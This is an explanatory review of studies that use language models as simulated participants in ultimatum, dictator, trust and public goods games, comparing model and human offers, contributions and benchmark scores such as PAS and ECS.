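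Polachek and colleagues gave ten models the instructions from the Indian experiment, including the advice to offer as little as possible. They began each prompt by asking the model to respond as if it were human, then stated its existing wealth as either 0 or 493 rupees, the average that some of the villagers had earned beforehand. They also added a fifth stake, 200,000 rupees, and collected 150 answers for each combination of game, wealth and stake.

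The models also played a dictator game, which Andersen and colleagues had not run, with nearly the same wording as the ultimatum game. Because the second player can refuse only in the ultimatum game, the gap between a player's ultimatum offer and dictator gift roughly measures how much the player adds to avoid rejection. The gap is large among people. When Forsythe and colleagues had people divide $5 in 1994, 65% of proposers offered half or more, but only 21% of dictators gave that much.

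The table shows average ultimatum offers at the four original stakes and, in the last column, the dictator gift averaged over the same stakes.

| | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 24% | 17% | 14% | 12% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 44% | 43% | 42% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 35% | 37% | 37% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9% | 39% | 39% | 28% | 15% |
| Opus 4.1 | 23% | 37% | 8% | 14% | 4% |
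| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 36% | 37% | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 18% | 32% | 25% | 49% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5% | 1% | 19% | 1% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Two of the model names are uncertain because the main text lists GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the appendix gives the technical identifiers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

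Only the first five models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not at 200,000 rupees. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five do not understand the strategic side of the game. The advice in the instructions suggests another explanation. The ultimatum prompt contains a long argument that a sensible responder will accept anything, while the dictator prompt contains only a reminder that giving less means keeping more. A model that is easily persuaded might therefore offer little in the ultimatum game even if it can predict that people reject low offers. Running both games without the advice would help separate the two explanations.

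GPT-5.1 offered about 45% on average, while villagers who had read the same advice offered 19%. Proposers who receive no such advice usually offer about 40%, so GPT-5.1 behaved much like people in ordinary experiments. An economist who used it to pilot the Indian experiment would have expected few low offers.

No model reproduced the human response to the stakes. Among the villagers, a tenfold increase in the stake lowered the offer by about 4.6 percentage points. The estimate for Opus 4.1 is close, at 4.4 points, but its offers rose from 23% to 37%, dropped to 8% and then rose to 14% as the stake increased. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell each time the stake increased, but they started at 6%. Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 40% in all 300 of its answers at 200 rupees and again at 2,000 rupees, then exactly 30% at 20,000.

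Small changes in the prompt often mattered more than the stakes. Polachek and colleagues tested a second version of the prompt that repeated, at the end, the request to respond like a human. They estimate that this sentence raised offers by about 30 points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 for Opus 4.1, and lowered them by 7 for Sonnet 4.5. Among the villagers, a thousandfold increase in the stake changed the average offer by only 12 points. Nine of the ten models also offered less when the prompt said they already had wealth, but existing wealth had no significant effect on the villagers' offers.

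### Selfish, human-like and over-generous offers

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, used short prompts that gave no advice. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the opponent was a person or another AI, and whether the model played for itself or advised a human user. They aimed for 50 answers per combination and discarded incomplete or inconsistent ones. They also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as a responder.

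| | Average offer | Change per tenfold rise in the sum | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | −13.2 points | 36.3% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | −5.5 points | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | −9.3 points | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33.1% | −5.1 points | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | +5.7 points | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +0.3 points | 0.2% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three modes. In the selfish mode, which they name after Spock from *Star Trek*, the model offers almost nothing and accepts almost anything. In the human mode it aims for a fair split, and in the altruistic mode it gives away well over half. The same model can switch between modes. Llama 3.3 offered practically everything when it played for itself against another AI, but suggested offering about 20% of $10 when it advised a human user.

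Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew, which Araujo and Uhlig describe as a move towards the textbook solution. For Llama 3.2 it was equally a move towards the offers people make, since its average offer fell from about 83% of $10 to about 44% of $10,000.

Most explanations for very generous offers described rejection as the main danger. Mistral, for example, advised a user with $10 to keep $1 and give the other AI $9. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the cause is training on human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate as helpful. They did not test the same models before and after that training, so this remains a guess. The prompt's wording may also have contributed. It gives the player "$10 to distribute" between the two sides, but in the answer form, "amount to distribute" means only the other player's share. A weak model could easily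 enter the full $10 by mistake, and five of the six models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

### Reasoning ability and borrowed human traits

If models simply became more rational as they improved, their offers should move towards zero. Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-Like Decision Making*, looked for this trend by comparing simulated players with 1,000 MobLab decisions. They tested four set-ups, which they ranked from the weakest reasoning to the strongest:

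- GPT-3.5 with plain instructions
- GPT-4 with plain instructions
- GPT-4 with ten real human choices as examples
- GPT-4 with the same examples and a written reason for each

With plain instructions, almost every GPT-4 player offered exactly half of the 100 coins. With examples, some offered 40 instead. When the examples came with reasons, 40 became the most common offer at most settings and the peak at 50 disappeared. As responders, players given examples, with or without reasons, accepted almost every offer above 20 coins and rejected almost every offer of 10 or less, whereas people's acceptance rate rises gradually with the size of the offer.

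Kitadai and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning moved the choices towards what theory predicts and away from what people choose. The responders' behavior supports this better than the offers do. An offer of 40 is still far from zero and close to the human average, although it is no longer the most common human choice. The ranking of the set-ups also depends on the assumption that examples and written reasons improve reasoning, but they may just have given the model different choices to copy.

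Later models do not show a consistent trend. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, fits the pattern. Its most common offer in the tests by Polachek and colleagues was one rupee. Its written reasoning mentions that people usually offer 30 to 40%, so it may have been recalling research as well as working out the game. Tests with altered payoffs can examine this possibility. GPT-5 mini also fits the pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 38% where the older Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2%, and GPT-5.1 offered about twice as much as GPT-4. A capable model can reason its way to a tiny offer if it expects a selfish responder, or to an offer near half if it expects an ordinary person.

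The Tokyo group later tried to correct the models with data on individual people. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) used a survey of 1,000 Americans that had measured 21 traits, such as altruism, patience and dislike of inequality, with money at stake. They gave each of 1,000 simulated players the measured traits, age and gender of one real participant, then measured the Wasserstein distance between the players' choices and MobLab data. The table shows this distance without traits and with either all 21 traits or six, whichever gave the better result.

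| | Proposers: without → with traits | Responders: without → with traits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.13 → 0.92 | 0.29 → 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.25 → 1.08 | 0.33 → 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 → 1.00 | 0.23 → 0.08 |

The distance fell by 58 to 69% for responders but by only 14 to 33% for proposers. Kitadai and colleagues reasonably attribute the difference to the proposer's added task of predicting what someone else will accept. A responder only judges an offer already made, which depends largely on traits such as dislike of inequality.

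The traits improved the results partly by making the players differ from one another. Without traits, all 1,000 players received the same prompt, and the researchers had set the models' random variation to zero. Any varied personal details might have spread the answers out, and the experiment had no control group with irrelevant details. The traits and the game data also came from different people. Even so, the result counts against a strong version of Teo's argument that engineering cannot close the gap between models and people, because a description of real people removed more than half of that gap for responders in this game.

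### Three targets for one offer

Researchers who want models to stand in for people are right to score them against human averages, because a model that offers 45% where people offer 19% will give them a wrong forecast. But the average depends on the instructions and the stakes, so it has to come from people in the same situation. The human average is also a poor target for an agent that bargains for a client, because people make costly mistakes, as the MobLab proposers did when they offered less than half.

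The textbook solution is to make the smallest possible offer, which anyone can work out without collecting data. It is a sensible target when the other side is a program that accepts any gain, as GPT-5 mini nearly does. Against people, it can be very expensive. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a human responder accepts 25% or more and rejects anything less. Under that assumption, GPT-5 mini would have lost its client 92% of the achievable earnings when advising one person against another, because it usually offered far less than 25%.

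An agent that deals with people could instead aim for the offer that earns the most given how often people really reject. Suppose it has $100 to divide with someone who responds as the MobLab players did. The three targets then recommend different offers:

- **Human average:** The agent offers about $40. A line that Kitadai and colleagues fitted to a sample of these records puts acceptance at about 70% for offers just under half, and lower for smaller ones. The agent therefore earns less than 0.70 × $60 = $42.
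- **Textbook solution:** The agent offers $1. To match the $46 that an equal split earns, it would need 46% of people to accept, which is unlikely when most people reject offers of 20% or less.
- **Best reply to real people:** The agent offers $50. Because 92% of people accept, it earns 0.92 × $50 = $46.

The accuracy of this third target depends on the data on rejections. If people behaved as Araujo and Uhlig assumed, the best offer would be $25, which would earn $75. Their method therefore scores an equal split as a loss of a third of the possible earnings. When their DeepSeek model advised one person playing against another, it suggested offering about 48%, which they scored as a 31% loss. Against the MobLab players, the same advice would have been much better than that score suggests. Part of the difference may come from procedure, since people who name their minimum in advance, as the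 MobLab responders did, tend to reject more.

The best offer also changes with the stakes. Multiplying the share the Indian proposers kept by the acceptance rate gives their approximate earnings: 41% of the sum at 20 rupees, 53% at 200, 69% at 2,000 and 88% at 20,000. These figures are somewhat too high, because responders probably rejected the lowest offers most often. At 20 rupees, the proposers would have earned more from an equal split if more than 82% of responders had accepted it. At 20,000 rupees, an equal split would have earned them at most 50%.

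An agent that followed this target would therefore offer the smallest shares when a refusal would cost the other person the most. That may earn a client the most money, but the client may not want an AI to act that way in their name.

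## The trust game and the reproduction of published effects

A proposer in the ultimatum game has a practical reason to share, because the responder can refuse the offer. Investors in the trust game usually send money even without that threat. Economists often treat the amount sent as a measure of trust, and several research groups have tested whether language models send as much as people do. But an agent can send the same amount as people for a different reason, and it will then react differently when the rules change.

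### The original experiment

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) designed the trust game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* to rule out the usual reasons for trusting a stranger. The players played together only once, could not make a contract and could not punish each other. Even the experimenters did not know who had made which choice.

The participants were 32 pairs of undergraduates at the University of Minnesota. Investors and trustees each started with $10, and the experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a university teaching page, lists the choices. Thirty of the 32 investors sent something, five sent all $10, and the average amount sent was $5.16.

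Trustees returned $4.66 on average, so investors lost an average of $0.50, but outcomes varied widely. Twelve of the 28 trustees whose investor had sent more than $1 returned nothing or $1, and another 12 returned more than the investor had sent. Ashraf et al. (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that investors have lost money in many later experiments too. If people sent money only as an investment, they would be repeatedly making the same mistake.

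Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs, who first read a summary of what the earlier players had done. On average, investors sent $5.36, slightly more than before, and trustees returned $6.46, for a gain of $1.10 to the investor. The increase in the amount sent was not statistically significant, and the evidence for the increase in returns was weak. Still, the human baseline may depend on what players know about earlier results, and a language model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment.

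### Separating trust from generosity

The amount an investor sends can reflect trust, generosity or a willingness to take risks. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, separated some of these motives by comparing three games, each with different students at the University of Arizona:

- **Trust game:** 32 investors played under the original rules.
- **Dictator game with tripling:** 30 investors could also send any part of $10, but the other player could not return anything.
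- **Trustee's choice alone:** 32 trustees started with the sums that the trustees in the first game had after the transfer, and their partners started with what those investors had left. The trustees could then give money to their partners, who had not chosen to send them anything.

Investors sent $5.97 on average in the trust game and $3.63 in the dictator game, which offered no chance of a return. About 61% of the money sent in the trust game therefore seems to reflect generosity, and Cox attributes the remaining $2.34 to trust. Trustees returned $4.94 when the investor had chosen to send the money and gave $2.06 when nobody had. Cox interprets this $2.88 difference as reciprocity, the wish to repay a kindness.

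The result for investors has replicated better than the result for reciprocity. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the comparison with online workers and found trust but no robust reciprocity. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, found the same with another online sample from the United States. The original evidence for reciprocity was also weaker, since one of Cox's three statistical tests did not detect it. The students in the original experiment may have differed from the online participants, or the original result may have been partly due to chance.

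Cox's comparison leaves trust mixed with a willingness to take risks, because only the trust game exposes the investor to an uncertain return. Bohnet and Zeckhauser addressed this in 2004 with two gambles that have the same payoffs. The player can take a safe $10, or accept a chance p of $15 and otherwise receive $8. In one version another person's choice decides the outcome, and in the other version pure chance does. A player who cares only about average earnings should accept in both versions when

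15p + 8(1 − p) > 10

which means when p is above about 29%. If a player demands better odds in one version than in the other, the difference cannot come from attitudes to risk alone.

### GPT-4 as an investor

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied these comparisons to language models. It tested GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5 and several smaller open models, all of them now outdated. Each model played as 53 fictional people, each with a name, age, job and background written by GPT-4. The table compares GPT-4 with people in two pairs of games. In the second pair, the player chose between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of a better outcome, which depended on a person in one game and on a lottery in the other.

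| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent in the trust game | $6.0 | $6.9 |
| Sent in the dictator game with tripling | $3.6 | $6.3 |
| Accepted the risk when it depended on a person | 54% | 72% |
| Accepted the risk when it depended on a lottery | 29% | 21% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 closely resembles people. The differences between the paired games do go in the same direction for both, but their sizes don't match. People sent 40% less when the trustee could not return anything, while GPT-4 sent only 9% less, so it behaved mainly like a generous giver. An economist who used GPT-4 to forecast the effect of removing repayment would greatly underestimate it. In the second pair of games, GPT-4 overreacted, with a gap of 51 percentage points between the person and the lottery, compared with 25 for people.

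The human figures in the first pair are Cox's and come from only 62 students. The 95% confidence interval for the human difference of $2.34 runs from about $0.40 to $4.30, which just includes GPT-4's difference of $0.60. The human data show fairly clearly that people send more when they can get something back, but the sample is too small to show how much more.

Xie and colleagues also had 16 pairs of GPT-4 players repeat the trust game over several rounds. They looked for three patterns common among people: trustees return more than the investor sent, the share returned stays stable, and the amounts do not fluctuate much. Each pattern appeared in at least 87.5% of the GPT-4 pairs. This is an easy test, since a program that always sent $5 and returned $7.50 would pass it. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports larger differences between models and people in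 repeated play. ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard resembled people at the start of a single game but repaid trust differently when the game continued.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

Instead of comparing games, a researcher could ask the model why it sent the money. Xie and colleagues had each model write down its beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing. GPT-4 wrote about "putting faith in people" in the trust game and about fairness and kindness in the dictator game. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign of humanlike reasoning. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects that such written reasoning does not reliably explain what a model does.

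Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this link directly in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* They asked three open models how traits such as age, education and openness affect the amount a person sends, then had the same models play as 50 people with those traits. With the rules of the game in the prompt, the median correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was only 0.4 to 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. When the models predicted dollar amounts instead, their estimates of the share of the variation that openness would explain were off by 54 to 56 percentage points. What a model says about who trusts more is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when it plays those people, so Cox's method of changing the game is the better test.

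*Social Priors* (2026) comes close to combining the two approaches. It uses the games of Xie and colleagues to compare prosocial and antisocial versions of language models, and measures the return a model predicts and the amount it sends. When the models had no record of the other player's behavior, the prosocial versions predicted higher returns and sent more. After ten exchanges in which the other player had repaid them, the antisocial versions sent $7.30 to an unspecified person but only $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant. The prosocial versions sent about $8.60 to each. The amount a model sends can change with its training and with a few words about its partner.

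Newer models do not always behave more like people. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) describes a "collapse" of trust in the newer GPT models of the time. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured what 20 models expect from trustees. Each model saw five past exchanges and predicted the share of the money that a trustee would return. The researchers generated five new exchanges from that prediction and repeated the cycle 30 times so that the starting examples lost their influence.

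GPT-4.1 came closest to the human results, in which trustees return 37.2% on average, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. At 37.2%, an investor gets back about $1.12 for each dollar sent, a small profit. GPT-4.1's match is little evidence of how well it predicts individual trustees, because the human figures come from Johnson and Mislin's collection, which records the average of each experiment. Individual trustees vary far more than these averages, and many in Berg's experiment returned almost nothing.

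### A benchmark built from published experiments

A single game cannot show whether an agent is a good substitute for human participants in general. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces HumanStudy-Bench, which reconstructs 12 published experiments and runs them with language models as participants. Four are economic or strategic games, including the trust game of Berg and colleagues and a comparison of ultimatum and dictator offers. The others cover judgment and social psychology. The benchmark includes 45 hypotheses about human behavior drawn from these experiments, four of them from the trust game.

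The researchers tested ten models, each with four kinds of prompt, and simulated 6,588 participants for each combination. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

The first of the benchmark's two scores, the Probability Alignment Score (PAS), measures whether people and agents show an effect in the same direction. For each statistical test, Liu and colleagues estimate the probability that the true effect is positive, negative or zero, once from the human results and once from the agents' results. The score is the probability that the two agree:

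PAS = (h₊ × a₊) + (h₋ × a₋) + (h₀ × a₀)

Here h stands for the human probabilities and a for the agents'. Suppose the human results give a 95% probability of a positive effect and 5% of no effect. If the agents' results give 90% and 10%, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. If they give 10% and 90%, the score falls to 0.14. If they give 50% each, the score is 0.50.

The second score, the Effect Consistency Score (ECS), measures whether the effects are the right size. It uses standardized effect sizes, mainly Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual choices. In Cox's experiment, investors sent $2.34 more in the trust game and the standard deviation was about $3.87, so d is about 0.6. In its simplest form, the score is:

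ECS = 1 − (average squared difference between agent and human effects) / (the same quantity if the two were unrelated)

A score of 1 means that every effect has the right size, and a score of 0 means that the agents' effect sizes are unrelated to the human ones.

The best combination of model and prompt reached a PAS of 0.589, and the best ECS was 0.292. To find out what a good score would be, Liu and colleagues simulated new human samples of the original size, assuming the published effects were exactly right. These samples scored 0.848 on PAS and 0.972 on ECS. About a quarter of the agents' individual test scores were above 0.9 and almost a third were below 0.1, so the PAS values near 0.5 come mostly from averaging effects the agents clearly reproduced with effects they clearly missed.

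The agents showed no effect or the opposite effect in half of the comparisons where people showed an effect in one direction. When the agents' effects were in the right direction, 54% of them were less than half or more than twice the published size. Strategic games were the weakest area, with an average PAS 0.18 lower than in social psychology.

Exaggerated effects were more common than understated ones. This may be partly because the models' answers fell in a narrow range, as they did in the MobLab games. If agents reproduced Cox's difference of $2.34 exactly but their choices varied only half as much as people's, d would double from 0.6 to 1.2, and the benchmark would count the effect as exaggerated even though the difference in dollars was correct.

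### Richer descriptions of participants

Xie and colleagues gave their agents personal backgrounds because human participants have them. Liu and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help. They started with no description, then added an instruction to act as a human participant, then details such as age and gender, and finally a life story. The table shows the average change in PAS at each step and the number of hypotheses for which the score rose or fell by more than 0.02.

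| Added to the prompt | Average change | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to act as a participant | −0.017 | 15 | 15 |
| Age, gender and similar details | +0.034 | 21 | 12 |
| Life story | −0.007 | 15 | 11 |

Only the personal details helped on average, and even that gain is uncertain because it depends on which 12 experiments the benchmark includes. The life stories had large effects that mostly canceled out. For Gemini 3 Flash, they raised the score on judgment tasks from 0.62 to 0.67 but lowered it on strategic games from 0.45 to 0.20. Selecting the prompt with the best score on judgment tasks would therefore have meant using the worst one for economic games.

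### Whether a published effect is the truth

Both scores treat the published result as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues scored a hypothesis only if later human research supported it, either by testing nearly the same comparison (21 hypotheses) or by confirming the broader effect (24). This makes the direction of the effects fairly reliable, but their sizes still come from the original experiments.

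The size of a published effect can be far off. In the 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers had a d of 1.58. For the same hypothesis, Liu and colleagues cite later estimates of about 0.40, from the collection of Oosterbeek and colleagues, and 0.39, from a study of small-scale societies. An agent that produced an effect of 0.40 would match this later evidence, but the benchmark would count it as far too small.

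The figure of 0.40 is itself doubtful. Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled ultimatum games, so their data do not directly measure the difference from dictator games. Their average offer was 40.4% of the sum, and the benchmark's 0.40 may be this share mistaken for an effect size. On average, proposers offer 10 to 20 percentage points more than student dictators give. If individual choices have a standard deviation of about 20 points, d is roughly between 0.5 and 1.0, which is well below 1.58 but probably above 0.40.

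Published effect sizes are often too large. In 2016 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments published in two leading economics journals between 2011 and 2014. They found a significant effect in the original direction in 11 (61%). The average effect was about two thirds of its original size.

One cause is that journals prefer significant results, and small experiments reach significance only when the measured effect is large. With about 30 people per group and choices as varied as in Cox's experiment, a difference has to exceed about $1.64 to be significant in the one-sided test that Cox used. If the true difference were $1, every experiment of this size that detected it would overstate it by at least 64%.

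The count of effects that were less than half or more than twice the published size allows for this typical shrinkage, but the ECS and the benchmark's reference value of 0.972 do not. The reference value assumes that the published sizes are exact, so a perfect simulation of people would probably score lower. This is unlikely to explain a best score of 0.292, because the agents also got the direction wrong in half of the comparisons.

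Incomplete descriptions of the original experiments add to the uncertainty. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a published paper into a program for running the experiment with simulated participants. Twelve social scientists each tried it on a study they knew, and together had to review 98 points that the tool marked as missing, unclear or contradictory. Liu, Shang and colleagues recommend using such simulations to check a procedure before people take part, not as evidence about people.

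Cox's three games show why several replications make a better target than one famous experiment. In all three samples, investors sent more when the other player could repay them, so an agent that sends the same amount either way is probably unlike people in this respect. An agent that returns the same amount whether or not the investor chose to send it would match both online samples but not Cox's students.

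## Public goods games and the decline of cooperation

Most of the tests so far compare single choices. In a repeated game, players see what the others did and then choose again, so the human data show how choices change over several rounds. In the public goods game, contributions usually fall. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60% of the endowment. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing.

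An agent can match the average contribution in such a record without reproducing the decline. If people's contributions fall steadily from 10 tokens to 2 over nine rounds, they average 6, and so does an agent that gives 6 every time. An economist who relied on that agent would not learn when cooperation breaks down or what might prevent it. To reproduce the decline, an agent has to react to the other players roughly as people do. Errors can also build up, because players respond to what happened in earlier rounds.

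### Why contributions fall

The main explanation is conditional cooperation, the willingness to contribute more when others contribute more. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured it with 44 students at the University of Zurich. The students played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and the usual return of 0.4 per token. They first chose how much to contribute, then filled in a table stating how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20.

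A die roll selected one member of each group, and that student's table determined their contribution. The other three made their ordinary contributions. Any entry in the table could cost money, so the students had a reason to take all of them seriously. They also knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A selfish student would have entered 0 in every row.

Thirteen students (30%) did that. Another 22 (50%) were conditional cooperators, but only four of them matched the others' average exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and just 11.9% of the entries in this group's tables were above the others' average. Six students (14%) roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three followed other patterns.

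These reactions are enough to make contributions fall. In the hypothetical groups below, every cooperator contributes 10 tokens in the first round and then gives a fixed share of the other three members' average contribution in the previous round. The table shows the average contribution per member.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who match the others exactly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
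| Four who give 90% of the others' average | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Three who give 90%, and one free-rider | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

In the last group, each cooperator sees contributions of 10, 10 and 0 after the first round. The average is 6.67, so each cooperator gives 6 in the second round, and they respond to these lower contributions in the third. A single free-rider speeds up the decline considerably. With the shares found in Zurich, about three quarters of randomly formed groups of four would contain at least one free-rider.

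Fischbacher and colleagues call this explanation tentative. It assumes that people keep reacting the same way as they gain experience. A game played once cannot establish this, although the students gave almost the same answers when they filled in the table again afterwards. If the explanation is right, the decline depends on the mix of people in a group as well as on each person's reactions. Researchers who fill a group with copies of one model remove much of that mix.

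### What punishment changes

When cooperators can respond to a free-rider only by giving less, they also hurt the other cooperators. Fehr and Gächter tested what happens when players can punish individual members directly. Their 112 participants, also students in Zurich, played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, they saw each member's contribution and could then assign punishment points. Each point took away 10% of what the recipient had earned in that round. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten points to the same person cost 30.

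A few punishment points are enough to make free-riding unprofitable. Without punishment, a lone free-rider among full contributors earns 44 tokens instead of 32. If each of the others spends 1 token on one point, the free-rider loses 30% and ends with 30.8. But a selfish player would never punish, because punishment costs money and anonymity prevented players from building a reputation. If everyone were selfish, contributions would therefore be zero whether or not punishment was available.

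The students did punish, and more heavily the further a member's contribution fell below the others'. With punishment, students in groups that changed every round contributed 58% of their tokens on average, two to four times as much as without it. The working paper of the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999), reports that in the last round between 53 and 75% of the students gave nothing without punishment, while 82.5% gave everything with punishment in groups that stayed together. The effect is not universal, since people in some cities also punish generous players.

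This gives researchers a treatment effect to look for in AI agents, in addition to the decline itself.

### Reasoning models in a group with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose one of two groups and decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's fund, which was multiplied by 1.6. In one group, members could also spend up to 20 more tokens on sanctions. For each token spent, a member could either give another member 1 token or take away 3.

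The human figures come from an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared these figures with results from four conventional models and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
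|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 0.22 |
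| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 0.60 |

All the reasoning models contributed less on average than the conventional ones, but only o1-mini slid steadily into free-riding. One of its agents gave 10 tokens in the first round, lost money to punishment, moved to the group without sanctions and gave nothing from then on. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly kept to a fixed amount of around 10 tokens, while o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort switched back and forth. Within o3-mini, more reasoning effort went with higher average contributions, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. But o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini ran only once, while the others ran five times.

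Llama's average is close to the human average, but its agents reached it differently. People at first preferred the group without sanctions and moved to the group with sanctions over time. Llama's agents chose the group with sanctions almost every time, so they must have started there. People also punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama's agents almost only rewarded one another. A reward in this game just moves a token from one player to another, so the group gains nothing.

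Zelmer found that people generally contribute more when the return is higher, but in single runs with the multiplier raised to 2.5, o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4 and Llama's stayed at about 18.8. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the game as a community project, o1-mini's rate of free-riding fell from 69% to 46%, also in a single run.

### Newer models and the last round

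Results from later models do not support a simple link between reasoning and free-riding. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including three public goods games and four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% among people who play the prisoner's dilemma once. Which company built a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

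The models differ further in the last of ten rounds, when a player who cooperates cannot expect anything in return. Only 10 to 20% of people still cooperate at that point in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated in 57% of cases in the last round. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% throughout. Two models with similar average cooperation can therefore leave a partner with very different results in the last round.

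Affonso suggests that Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but the design makes this hard to tell because the nine most advanced models played only against simple programs, such as one that always defects (refuses to cooperate), and played each combination only once. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after the other player cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Its decline to 57% may therefore largely reflect which programs it faced. Gemini's drop to zero in a single round is harder to explain this way and looks like a deliberate response to the end of the game.

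### Players with a fixed depth of reasoning

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, examined the decline more closely. Level-k theory sorts players into levels by how many steps of reasoning they take, as in the beauty contest. Teo proposes that a language model recognises the type of game, adopts the level it associates with that type, and stays at that level without learning from the rounds it plays.

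The experiment used one family of models, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo varied the randomness of the answers, the numerical precision of the model, the wording of the prompt and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions. This gave 360 combinations. Each played ten rounds in groups of four, with the same payoffs as in Zurich. The human baseline was 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, who had played the same game in an experiment published in 2008.

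People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Contributions declined in only a few combinations, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model with a competitive prompt, and the steepest decline was 0.63 tokens per round. The average Wasserstein distance between the models' choices and people's was 4.5 to 6.5 tokens out of 20, depending on model size. In SILICA, another benchmark, no model matched people's contributions in the final round either.

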